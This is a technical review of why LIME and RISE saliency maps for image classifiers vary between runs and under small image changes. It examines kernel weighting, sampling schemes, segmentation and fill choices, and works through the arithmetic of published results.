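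Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, varied the number and shape of the regions. They trained a ResNet-50 on scanned documents and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. For each page, they kept the regions fixed, ran LIME repeatedly and computed the rank correlation between the coefficients from different runs. The correlation averaged 0.98 for a 4 × 4 grid, 0.79 for SLIC superpixels and 0.43 for quickshift superpixels. Regions that combined text boxes with a grid gave 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid and 0.62 with a 30 × 10 grid. Using more masks raised the agreement between runs, but finer segmentations needed many more masks to reach the same level.

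Telnoff and colleagues used no ridge penalty, and by their formula the weights of typical masks differ only by a factor of about two, so neither the penalty nor the weighting can explain the low agreement. That result fits the simpler explanation that each run estimated too many coefficients from too few images. The surrogates also fitted poorly, and with SLIC they explained only 22 percent of the variance in the scores.

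*Inpainting Insights* reports better repeatability for LIME. It ran each method ten times on each of 100 images, again with fixed superpixels, and measured agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. LIME scored 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.88. The two inpainting variants, LILI and LIME-G, were less repeatable, scoring 0.852 and 0.723. However, these figures cover only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, whose ranks are the easiest to reproduce. Telnoff and colleagues ranked all regions, and on a document page many of these are blank paper with a true coefficient near zero.

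### Tiny weights and the ridge penalty

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give a different explanation for LIME's instability. They set the distance between a masked image and the original to the Euclidean distance between their vectors. If h superpixels are hidden, the weight of the masked image is

π = exp( −h / ν² )

With the usual kernel width ν of 0.25, each hidden superpixel multiplies the weight by e^(−1/ν²) = e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. The table compares the resulting weights for an image with 20 superpixels to those from the cosine distance, the default in LIME's published code.

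| Visible superpixels out of 20 | Chance that a random mask has this number | Weight with Euclidean distance | Weight with cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 17 | 1 in 920 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 in 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |

Under the Euclidean distance, a run of 1,000 masks contains practically no image that counts. What this does to the map follows from the equation for the coefficients. Tan and colleagues use a surrogate without an intercept. Setting the derivative of its weighted squared error plus penalty to zero gives

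( Σᵢ πᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ + λI ) β = Σᵢ πᵢ yᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector of zeros and ones for masked image i, yᵢ its score and I the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the first sum is negligible beside the penalty term λI, so

β ≈ (1/λ) Σᵢ πᵢ yᵢ zᵢ

All the coefficients are close to zero, and their order is determined by the mask closest to the original image, which is the one that hides the fewest superpixels. Among 1,000 masks of 20 superpixels, the closest mask typically hides three. A mask that hides four has a weight nine million times smaller. The map gives one value to the 17 superpixels visible in the closest mask and almost nothing to the other three. The next run has a different closest mask and therefore a different map. If the sample also includes the unmasked image, which has a weight of 1, every coefficient rises by nearly the same amount, but the differences between them still come from the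 closest mask.

Using more masks stabilizes LIME's maps only slowly, because the sample has to contain some masks that hide almost nothing. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on 100 ImageNet images with ten seeds each and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index stayed around 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. That is close to chance if the image has only 40 superpixels, since two random lists would share ten. Giving all masks the same weight made LIME clearly more stable at small kernel widths. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because the tiny weights still left the regression with almost no usable data.

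Tan and colleagues explicitly chose the setting that produces the weights in this analysis, and they describe it as LIME's recommendation for images. With the default cosine distance, the weights are far larger and the penalty hardly matters. Their Jaccard index of 0.4 therefore does not measure LIME with its default settings, where ordinary sampling error is the more plausible cause of variation. The exact form of the kernel makes less difference. In DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, the kernel takes the square root of the exponential, which halves the exponent, but a half-masked image with 20 superpixels would still have a negligible Euclidean weight of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

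### Drawing masks that already lie near the image

GLIME removes the weights by changing how it draws the masks. Instead of drawing all masks with equal probability and then giving most of them almost no weight, it draws each mask with a probability proportional to its weight. For the Euclidean kernel this is easy, because the weight is a product with one factor per superpixel. Each superpixel can therefore be drawn independently, and is visible with probability

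1 / (1 + e^(−1/ν²))

Every masked image then counts equally in the regression. Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial and prove that it is equivalent to LIME if the penalty is rescaled by the average weight of LIME's masks. With the same kernel, the two methods approach the same coefficients as the number of masks grows.

Tan and colleagues also derive how many masks guarantee a given accuracy. In their appendix, the number grows with d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/ν²) for LIME and with d⁵ · e^(4/ν²) for GLIME-Binomial, while the main text gives an even larger bound for LIME. For d = 20 superpixels, the factor 2^(4d) is about 10²⁴. These bounds are far too large to use for choosing a sample size. At a kernel width of ν = 0.25, the factor e^(4/ν²) alone is 6 × 10²⁷, yet GLIME-Binomial gave stable maps in the experiments with 200 to 400 masks.

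At a width of 0.25, the formula gives each superpixel a probability of about one in nine million of being hidden. A run with 1,000 masks and 40 superpixels would therefore almost always consist of 1,000 copies of the unmasked image. The runs would agree because none contained any information for distinguishing the superpixels. The published scores do not fit this exactly, since the Jaccard index was 0.952 with 128 masks, and identical samples should give 1. The program may have hidden superpixels more often than the formula implies. Even so, high agreement at this width is weak evidence of a better estimate.

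At a kernel width of 0.5, GLIME-Binomial hides 1.8 percent of the superpixels, and its index with 1,024 masks was 0.77. At a width of 5, it hides almost half of them, much as ordinary LIME does, and the index was 0.66, which means that two runs shared about 16 of their 20 superpixels. The index of 0.66 is probably a better guide than 0.4 to LIME's repeatability with its default settings, because the masks have nearly equal weights both there and in GLIME-Binomial at a width of 5.

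GLIME can also sample by adding noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels, which removes the need for a fill. GLIME-Gauss uses normally distributed noise, and other versions use Laplace or uniform noise. With 1,024 samples, GLIME-Gauss had a Jaccard index of about 0.91 at all four kernel widths. Its samples also stay close to the original image, whereas LIME's masked ImageNet images lie at a distance of about 0.7 times the norm of the original. But the gain in stability comes partly from estimating how the score responds to small disturbances within a region, which can differ from the effect of removing the region. If a classifier's score is saturated at 0.99, for example, slight noise on a dog's head may barely change the score, while removing the head may make the classifier fail.

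### When half-masked images all get the same score

Even with reasonable weights, LIME's maps can still differ between runs if the masked images' scores are nearly all equal, as they were for the indigo bunting with the mean-colour fill. Scores are also nearly equal when a classifier returns almost zero for a class once half of the image is masked. The remaining variation may come from a few masks that happened to leave the right combination of regions visible, and another draw will contain different masks.

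Rashid and colleagues measure this with range coverage, which is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the scores, divided by the score of the unmasked image. They ran LIME ten times on each of 150 ImageNet images, at four levels of segmentation from 50 to 200 superpixels. When range coverage was low, LIME's coefficients tended to be almost uniform.

Their remedy is stratified sampling, which covers every level of masking evenly. For each mask, the program draws a number q between 0 and 1 and then leaves each superpixel visible with probability q. Every number of visible superpixels, from none to all, becomes equally likely. To keep the same target as ordinary LIME, the program multiplies the weight of a mask with i of d superpixels visible by

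(d + 1) · C(d, i) / 2^d

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i superpixels out of d. With 50 superpixels, this factor is 5.7 for a mask that leaves 25 visible and 0.0005 for one that leaves 40.

The correction undoes much of what stratifying adds, because it gives lightly masked images little weight in the fit. If the scatter is the same at every level of masking, 1,000 stratified masks of 50 superpixels carry about as much information as 250 ordinary ones, so the standard error doubles. Stratifying can help only if the scatter or the coefficients differ between levels. Rashid and colleagues argue that they often do, and in their plots for the hyena photograph, the scores vary far more at some levels than at others.

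In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, stratified sampling widened the range of scores, and the surrogate explained more of the variance on average. The coefficients also varied more relative to their mean, which they interpret as a clearer explanation, but noise can also spread the coefficients apart. Their heat maps of the hyena, averaged over ten runs, are better evidence because they kept highlighting the same spot as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200. However, the study did not compare individual seeds, so it does not show that a single stratified run is more repeatable than an ordinary one.

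Without the correction, every level of masking would count equally. Rashid and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. It would bring LIME closer to Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a score among features. It would estimate different coefficients from LIME's but make full use of the lightly masked images.

### Superpixels whose sign or rank changes

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which LIME runs can disagree. A superpixel's coefficient can change sign, so that the superpixel counts as evidence for the class in one run and against it in another. Superpixels can also change places in the ranking. Both happened with a photograph that the network Inception v3 classifies as an Egyptian cat with a probability of 0.45. Some of the five superpixels that most supported the class in one run counted against it in another.

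SLICE discards superpixels with unstable signs. It takes a set of masked images with their scores and draws new sets from it with replacement, 10,000 times by default. This imitates repeated runs without running the classifier again. SLICE fits a ridge regression to every resampled set and estimates the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that a superpixel's coefficient is positive or negative. The sign entropy is

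H = −p₊ · log₂ p₊ − p₋ · log₂ p₋

The entropy of a superpixel's sign is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. SLICE removes every superpixel with an entropy above 0 and repeats the procedure until the remaining ones are stable or it reaches a round limit. According to the paper's text, later rounds leave the discarded superpixels visible, but the printed algorithm only deletes their columns from the data, so their effects would still add scatter to the scores.

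A threshold of zero is strict because a coefficient must lie roughly four standard errors from zero for hardly any of its 10,000 resampled values to change sign. In the example with 50 superpixels and a standard error of 0.013, the five coefficients of 0.40 pass and those of 0.02 are very likely to fail. The selection therefore makes the map sparser as well as steadier, although Bora and colleagues do not measure sparseness. The map was empty, with no stable superpixel, for only one of 200 combinations of image and network.

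SLICE also replaces the black fill, which Bora and colleagues treat as LIME's standard, with a Gaussian blur. For each image and network, it chooses the blur strength at which the linear surrogate fits best, after correcting for the number of superpixels. The strengths that Bora and colleagues illustrate run from 0.1 to 1 pixel, so a "hidden" region stays recognisable. Such small changes in the image tend to produce nearly proportional changes in the score, which reduces the scatter relative to the coefficients. As with GLIME-Gauss, this also changes what the map measures. A superpixel's value now reflects how much the classifier needs its fine detail, not how much it needs the region's overall shape and colour.

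Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 images from each of two datasets, with two networks and 20 runs per image. Their consistency score multiplies the average stability of the signs by the average similarity of the rankings. SLICE scored much higher than both LIME and BayLIME, a Bayesian variant, in all four combinations of dataset and network. It scored nearly as high with the blur alone but improved less with the selection alone, so most of the improvement comes from the gentler perturbation. The ranking similarity mainly reflects the top-ranked superpixel, which receives about 89 percent of the weight at the setting they used.

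SLICE did slightly better than LIME on faithfulness tests that delete or insert superpixels, with median differences of 0.002 to 0.01 in the area under the score curve. But SLICE is slower, taking 89 seconds per image on Inception v3 against 19 for LIME. In that time LIME could process about four times as many masks, which would halve its sampling error, but the study did not compare the methods at equal running time.

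### What more masks cannot remove

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, groups changes caused by repeated runs and changes caused by altered inputs as one "stability issue". Using more masks reduces only the differences between repeated runs, because the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of masks grows still depend on the image, its superpixels and the fill. Garreau and Mardaoui derive formulas for these values.

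The fill alone can change which superpixel ranks first. Tan and colleagues compared maps with six fills, including black, white and the superpixel's mean colour. The Jaccard index for the top superpixel stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks. The segmentation also matters. The dataset's mean Insertion score varied 130.5 times as much when Bansal and colleagues changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed. This ratio understates the seed's effect on a single map, because random deviations cancel in the mean, while a coarser segmentation can shift the scores of many images in the same direction.

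Tan and colleagues also fixed the seed of the segmentation algorithm to isolate the sampling error, so every run on an image used the same superpixels. A slightly altered copy of the image can still get different superpixels, or the classifier may respond differently to the same ones. Even if LIME returned the same map in every run on a given image, its maps for the original and the copy could therefore highlight different regions.

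## Why a small change to the image can change LIME's map greatly

Suppose that someone adds faint noise to a photograph and runs LIME again, with enough masks to make the sampling error negligible. The noise affects the result in five steps:

1. The pixels' colours change slightly, so the segmentation algorithm may produce different superpixels.
2. The masked images change, because they contain the noise and perhaps different regions.
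3. The classifier gives the masked images different scores.
4. The coefficients shift with the scores.
5. A superpixel just below the selection cut-off may overtake one just above it.

LIME's segmentation and selection steps are discrete. Segmentation assigns each pixel to one superpixel, and selection either shows a superpixel or hides it, so a tiny change in the image can greatly change the result of either step. Scores and coefficients change gradually as long as the classifier's output does.

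### A swap at the selection cut-off

If a 224 × 224 image is divided into 50 equal superpixels, each has about 1,004 pixels. When LIME displays five of them, the binary map contains about 5,018 ones, and its norm is √5,018, or about 70.8. If the noise lifts the sixth-ranked superpixel above the fifth, the sixth replaces the fifth in the map, and about 2,007 pixels change by 1. The distance between the maps is then √2,007, or about 44.8, and the relative change is 44.8/70.8, or about 0.63. When LIME displays ten superpixels, replacing one gives a relative change of only 0.45, because the map's norm is larger.

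The noise that causes the swap can be very weak. If colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice. The image has 150,528 colour values, so the norm of the noise is about 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.9, and the ratio in the local Lipschitz estimate is about 11.5. If noise half as strong causes the same swap, the ratio doubles to 23, and at a tenth of the strength it is 115. When the two coefficients are exactly tied, an arbitrarily small change can swap them, so the ratio has no finite bound.

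How much the scores must change before two superpixels swap depends on the gap between their coefficients. With a wide kernel, the gap between superpixels i and j is

βᵢ − βⱼ = (average score with i visible and j hidden) − (average score with j visible and i hidden)

Masks that show both superpixels or hide both contribute equally to the two coefficients, so they do not affect the gap between them. To close the gap, the two averages must each move half that distance towards each other, or one must move the whole distance.

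In the earlier example with five coefficients of 0.40 and 45 of 0.02, the gap at the cut-off after the fifth superpixel is 0.38. To change the map, the averages on either side would each have to move 0.19 towards the other, and faint noise is unlikely to move them that far. In Arteaga's example, the coefficients on either side of the cut-off differ by only 0.00002, so a shift of 0.00001 in each average would change the map. The binary map looks equally definite in both cases, so the user cannot tell from it how small the gap was.

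### A coefficient map on fixed superpixels

The coefficient map has no cut-off. Garreau and Mardaoui express each coefficient, in the limit of many masks, as a combination of weighted average scores, with constants that depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width. If the superpixels stay the same, the image therefore affects the coefficients only through the scores of the masked images. The coefficients then vary continuously with the image if the classifier's output does and the fill is a fixed colour or the superpixel's mean colour.

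Suppose four of the 50 superpixels have a coefficient of 0.40, the fifth has 0.101, the sixth has 0.099 and the rest have 0. The noise swaps the values of the fifth and sixth. The binary map has a relative change of 0.63, as before. In the coefficient map, the same 2,007 pixels change by only 0.002 each, so the distance is 0.09 and the relative change is 0.0035. The relative change is the fairer measure because the two maps are on different scales and, as Rashid and colleagues note, only the ratios between LIME's coefficients are informative.

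The change in the whole coefficient map is also bounded. With a wide kernel, the squared changes of all the coefficients add up to at most four times the mean squared change in the masked images' scores. For 50 equal superpixels, the distance between the two coefficient maps is then at most 63 times the root-mean-square change in the scores. If the noise produces a root-mean-square change of 0.01, the maps differ by at most 0.63, which is 2.5 percent of the map's norm in the example.

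Adding noise to the image also changes the masked images by no more than it changes the original. A black fill removes the noise in the hidden regions, and a mean-colour fill averages it out. With half the pixels hidden, noise of norm 3.9 shrinks to about 2.7.

A continuous classifier can still be steep, so that even a faint change to the image changes its scores greatly. It may react to noise in the half-masked images that determine LIME's coefficients even if its score for the full photograph stays at 0.92. A robustness test that only checks whether the original image and its copy have similar scores can therefore attribute to LIME a change that comes from the classifier.

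### When the superpixels change

The comparison above assumed that both images have the same superpixels, but a tiny change in colour can split a superpixel or merge two. For each pixel, quickshift estimates the density of similar pixels around it. It then links the pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and cuts every link longer than the distance limit. Pixels that remain connected form a superpixel. Noise can redirect a link or push its length past the limit, which moves all the pixels that depend on that link into a different superpixel.

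A small shift in the border between two superpixels usually changes LIME's map only a little. If 30 pixels move from a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.40 to one with 0.02, and the coefficients stay the same, the relative change in the coefficient map is about 0.07.

Splitting a superpixel has a larger effect. Suppose a dog's head is one of the five superpixels that each have a coefficient of 0.40, and the noise splits it into two halves with 0.20 each. A display of the top five now includes only one half of the head, although the classifier depends on the whole head as much as before. About 500 pixels disappear from the binary map, a relative change of 0.32. In the coefficient map, the head's value drops by half, a relative change of 0.22.

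Garreau and Mardaoui's artificial classifier requires every pixel of a shape to be bright. If a superpixel border shifts so that even one pixel of the shape falls into a neighbouring superpixel, the coefficients of the two superpixels change from 1 and 0 to about 0.5 each. With superpixels of equal size, the relative change in the coefficient map is 0.71. A real network rarely depends this strictly on one pixel, so its coefficients should change less. But the example shows that a coefficient map, too, can change abruptly if the segmentation is free to change.

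### Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola provided the early evidence that LIME's maps change in this way. They tested LIME and SHAP on several kinds of data, and five other methods on images. Four of these use gradients or pass the score backwards through the network: plain saliency maps, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The fifth, occlusion, hides one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes.

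| Data | Classifier | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two dimensions | Linear support vector machine; two-layer neural network | Nearby points, for illustration |
| Standard tables from the UCI repository | Random forest | Search within ε = 0.1 |
| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants | Logistic regression | About 600 test cases, those within 0.1 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Convolutional network | Gaussian noise; search within 0.1 for 100 digits |
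| ImageNet photographs | ResNet | Search for a few images only |

On the artificial points, the explanations of the linear classifier were stable. Those of the neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points, and LIME's explanations often differed from SHAP's.

For the digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first added Gaussian noise that barely changed the predicted probability. The maps changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically in some cases. They then searched for the small change to each digit that most affected its map. Every method reacted strongly, especially LIME. They concluded that perturbation-based methods tend to be less stable than gradient-based ones.

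The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret. The paper presents the Lipschitz estimates as plots and doesn't describe rescaling the seven methods' maps to the same units. It also doesn't specify whether LIME's array was a binary map or a coefficient map. Nor does it specify whether LIME used the same masks for both images, so some of the measured change may be run-to-run variation.

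The classifier can also cause instability. A random forest's output is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so even an exact explanation of it would change abruptly at some points. The tests on tabular data therefore cannot separate instability caused by LIME and SHAP from instability caused by the classifier.

The mechanisms described above support Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's view that LIME is sensitive because its maps are sparse and based on superpixels. However, they cannot explain the results for occlusion, which uses no superpixels, random masks or cut-off. The classifier's reaction to partly hidden digits is a likely common cause of the results for LIME and occlusion.

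The natural photographs add little evidence about LIME. The search was too slow to repeat over many images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the published example uses a plain gradient-based saliency map instead of LIME. The network identified a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 in the original and 0.7307 in the altered copy, but the two saliency maps were very different, so gradient-based maps can be fragile too.

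### Superpixels drawn by hand

If the segmentation causes part of the instability, better regions might reduce it. LIMEcraft, a program by Hryniewska and colleagues, lets the user correct the superpixels by outlining an object or uploading a ready-made outline. An algorithm based on K-means clustering then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel crosses it.

The LIMEcraft paper tests the method on MNIST images of the digit 7 with Gaussian noise of increasing strength, using a small network trained on MNIST to 98 percent accuracy. It measures the Euclidean distance between the maps. LIMEcraft and ordinary LIME both used K-means segmentation, so they differed mainly in that LIMEcraft kept the outline of the digit fixed. LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's under strong noise, but the two methods performed about equally under weak noise.

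This measures robustness directly, but it covers only ten images, and the results appear as a box plot. The fixed outline helped only under strong noise, where the classifier's own response may also change considerably. It made no clear difference for slight changes, which are the ones that matter for robustness, possibly because the maps gave each superpixel the value −1, 0 or 1 and so kept a hard cut-off even when the outline stayed in place.

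Hryniewska and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare the two programs on five photographs. The participants rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, and some of the largest differences were in how well the superpixels' borders fitted. These ratings measure how useful people found the program, not how robust its maps are. Hryniewska and colleagues point out that manual outlining also carries a risk, because a user who overlooks a lesion will not outline it.

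### Regions from a segmentation network

Large segmentation networks can outline objects without user input. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces LIME's segmentation with Segment Anything (SAM), a network trained on many images to separate objects and their parts. The paper compares SAM with four conventional algorithms on 100 ImageNet images, using the network EfficientNetB4. The conventional algorithms were tuned to produce about as many regions as SAM, which averaged 21 per image. Each map showed at most three regions.

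Two of their tests can be compared with and without Gaussian noise. The preservation test checks whether the classifier still predicts the same class from the highlighted regions alone. The deletion test checks whether the prediction changes when those regions are hidden. The table shows how many of 100 images passed each test with ordinary LIME.

| Segmentation | Preservation, original | Preservation, noisy | Deletion, original | Deletion, noisy |
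|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 77 | 76 | 72 | 68 |
| SLIC | 74 | 72 | 39 | 40 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 58 | 33 | 32 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 62 | 43 | 39 |
| Watershed | 79 | 71 | 44 | 48 |

SAM scored best under noise, but most of its lead in the deletion test was already there without noise. The drop in score from the original to the noisy image is a better measure of robustness. In the preservation test, SAM's score fell by one image and SLIC's by two, while the other three algorithms' scores fell by eight to ten. In the deletion test, SAM's score fell by four, as much as any other algorithm's. With only 100 images, differences of this size may partly be due to chance.

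Neither test measures how much two maps differ. If LIME highlights a dog's head in the original and its body in the noisy copy, both maps can pass, even though they share no pixels. The results therefore show how well the maps' quality is preserved under noise, which is a related but weaker property than robustness.

SAM also made the maps sparser. The Gini index of the coefficients was 0.53, compared with 0.41 for quickshift. An object that SAM treats as one region can have one large coefficient, while a conventional algorithm often splits the object into several superpixels.

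The procedure still has all-or-nothing steps when it uses SAM. Knab and colleagues discard regions of fewer than 500 pixels and assign the resulting gaps to the nearest region, so a region that shrinks from 501 to 499 pixels disappears. They also display only regions whose coefficients exceed the average by more than 1.5 standard deviations, so the number of highlighted regions can change when a coefficient crosses that threshold.

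### Regions for documents and microscope images

In the document study by Telnoff and colleagues, some segmentations consisted only of the boxes that a text-recognition program draws around text. With these segmentations, the maps from repeated runs on an unchanged page reached a rank correlation of 0.93.

For this, Telnoff and colleagues used the Insertion test and its counterpart, a deletion test. The deletion test's score is low if the classifier's score falls quickly as the most important regions are removed.

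| Regions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The text boxes did best on both tests, but the last row suggests that part of their advantage comes from how the test works. With text boxes only, the blank parts of the page belong to no region, so they apparently stay visible throughout. When Telnoff and colleagues kept the same text boxes and added the rest of the page as one more region, the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

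Telnoff and colleagues also show how much a region's rank can depend on its borders. Many documents in the dataset carry identification codes that reveal the class, and classifiers use them as a shortcut. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of the 60 pages examined. With SLIC superpixels and the same classifier, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15 pages. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with its surroundings.

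Telnoff and colleagues did not test LIME on slightly changed pages. A fixed grid would have an advantage there because its borders don't depend on the pixels. Its coefficient map would change continuously with the image if the classifier were continuous and the fill suitable. Text boxes may be less steady because a faint word near the recognition program's detection limit can gain or lose its box.

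The case study *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, which used biological images, likewise measured only quality. The Felzenszwalb algorithm did about 33 percent better than quickshift with default settings, and quickshift with tuned parameters did about 37 percent better. Much of quickshift's weakness therefore came from its default settings. Felzenszwalb's results varied considerably from image to image, and it sometimes highlighted regions irrelevant to the decision.

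### How the fill affects the change

The fill determines which changes in the image reach the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers makes this explicit. If pixel u has the value ξᵤ, the fill has the value bᵤ there and the classifier gives the pixel a weight of λᵤ, the coefficient of superpixel j is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (ξᵤ − bᵤ), over all pixels u in superpixel j

Suppose we brighten the whole image by 0.01. With a black fill, bᵤ stays at 0 and every coefficient changes by 0.01 times the sum of its superpixel's weights. With a mean-colour fill, bᵤ also rises by 0.01, so the coefficients don't change. The mean colour therefore makes LIME fully robust to changes in brightness for a linear classifier. But it also makes LIME less faithful, because a superpixel whose weights are all equal always gets a coefficient of zero, even if the classifier depends heavily on the region's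 brightness.

The fill also determines how natural the masked images look. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports an experiment on 200 images in which the classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's grey-filled images "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). In another example, covering parts of the background with grey lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

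When nearly all masked images score close to zero, the coefficients are small and so are the gaps between them. A smaller shift is then enough to swap the ranks of two superpixels. But scores near zero may also change less under noise, so small gaps alone do not prove that the map is less robust, and only a test on changed images can show whether it is.

### Inpainted fills

LIME-G, the inpainting variant from the same paper, uses a network called DeepFill, whose fill removes the object more thoroughly than blur or grey does. In 1,000 photographs of birds with the bird covered, a classifier still recognised the species in 26 percent of the blurred versions, 13 percent of the grey ones and 9 percent of the inpainted ones. Random noise lowered this to 4 percent, but it looks less natural.

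The paper tested LIME-G on 2,000 images from each of two datasets, and its maps were modestly better than LIME's. On ImageNet, the error in locating the object fell from 28.1 percent with LIME to 26.6 percent with LIME-G, and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the deletion score fell from 0.192 to 0.158. The paper's robustness tests varied random seeds and other settings, not the image.

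*Inpainting Insights* introduced LILI in 2026, which uses a newer inpainting network called LaMa. LILI also enlarges the hidden area by a few pixels on every side, because a superpixel's border often leaves a thin rim of the object visible and LaMa can reconstruct the rest from it. In one photograph, LaMa painted three rose hips back into the gap until the larger mask hid their edges.

On the cropping test described earlier, LILI averaged −1.82 when the hidden area was enlarged by three pixels and −1.77 when it wasn't, both better than LIME's −1.63. Enlarging the hidden area also improved LIME-G, to −1.74 at best. For a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, while none of eight simple fills did. LILI's masked images were also more realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the features of generated images are closer to those of real ones, was 6.7,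 compared with 30.5 for LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. LILI took about 12 seconds per map, compared with 4 for LIME.

Like LIME-G's tests, these measure the quality of the maps and of the masked images, not robustness to changes in the image. Inpainting lowered agreement between runs in *Inpainting Insights* but raised it in LIME-G's seed test, perhaps because the two tests used different baselines. LIME-G was compared with a method that filled the gaps with grey, while LILI was compared with one that used the mean colour, which disturbs the image less.

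Inpainting could increase or reduce robustness. More natural masked images may keep the classifier in a range where its scores change smoothly. But what the inpainting network paints into a gap depends on all the pixels that remain visible, so a slight change near the gap could lead it to restore an object that it previously removed. The masked images could then differ by much more than the originals do, which cannot happen with a black or mean-colour fill on fixed superpixels. Enlarging the hidden area makes leftover rims less likely, but it doesn't stop the superpixels from splitting or merging, or remove the selection cut-off.

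## How RISE averages random masks, and why its map is nearly flat

RISE has no superpixels and no selection cut-off, so it lacks the two steps that can make LIME's map change abruptly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a procedure that works as follows for an image of 224 × 224 pixels:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which makes the values change gradually from one cell to the next.
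3. Cut a window of 224 × 224 pixels out of the enlarged grid at a random position. This shifts the mask by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier and record its score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat this N times and average the masks, weighting each by its score.

If Mᵢ(u) is the value of mask i at pixel u and fᵢ is the classifier's score for the image under that mask, the map's value at u is

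S(u) = [ Σᵢ fᵢ · Mᵢ(u) ] / (N · p)

Dividing by p compensates for the share of masks in which a pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues set p to 0.5 and used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

The RISE paper gives two reasons for starting from a coarse grid. If each pixel were visible or hidden independently, the masked image would be full of tiny dots, and small changes to such dots can greatly alter a network's score. There would also be 2^50,176 possible masks, compared with 2^49 grids, and a larger space takes more samples to explore. Enlarging the grid smoothly avoids sharp edges in the masked image.

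RISE multiplies the preprocessed image by the mask. After preprocessing, 0 represents the average colour of the training images, so fully masked pixels become a uniform, greyish colour and partly masked pixels fade towards it.

### Where the offset comes from

Without the smoothing, every mask value is 0 or 1, and S(u) estimates the average score over the masks that leave pixel u visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many perturbation methods into a common notation, derives the same result. This average is high for every pixel if the classifier still gives high scores to half-masked images. A patch of sky that has no effect on the "dog" score still gets the average "dog" score of all the masked images.

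The formula shows this directly. As the number of masks grows, S(u) approaches E[f · M(u)] / E[M(u)], where E stands for the average over all possible masks. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

S(u) = E[f] + Cov(f, M(u)) / E[M(u)]

The first term is the average score over all masks, which adds the same offset to every pixel. Only the second term depends on the pixel.

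For binary masks, the second term has a simpler form. Let D(u) be the average score with pixel u visible minus the average score with it hidden. Since the overall average is p times the first plus 1 − p times the second, the average with the pixel visible exceeds the overall average by (1 − p) · D(u), and

S(u) = E[f] + (1 − p) · D(u)

Suppose that the masked images have an average score of 0.30, that p is 0.5, and that D is 0.10 on a fifth of the image and 0 elsewhere. The map then has the value 0.35 on that fifth and 0.30 on the rest. Because this difference of 0.05 is small compared with the offset of 0.30, the important fifth holds only 22.6 percent of the map's total, and the Gini index is 0.026. Subtracting the minimum removes the offset, leaving 0.05 on the important fifth and 0 elsewhere, which raises the index to 0.80.

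The offset has the opposite effect on robustness scores. If a change to the image moves the important region to a different fifth of the image, the relative change is 0.10 in the raw map and 1.41 after subtracting the minimum.

Real maps have a similarly narrow range. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports values from 0.016 to 0.023 in the RISE map of one traffic sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 in that of another. A map whose values range from a to b has a Gini index of at most (√b − √a) / (√b + √a), which is about 0.09 for the first sign and 0.10 for the second. The lowest value in the second map is sixteen times the highest in the first, so no single threshold could separate important from unimportant pixels in both.

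### The same difference in LIME and RISE

D is also what LIME's coefficients estimate when the kernel is wide. If RISE used LIME's superpixels and binary masks, its map would be

S = E[f] + β/2

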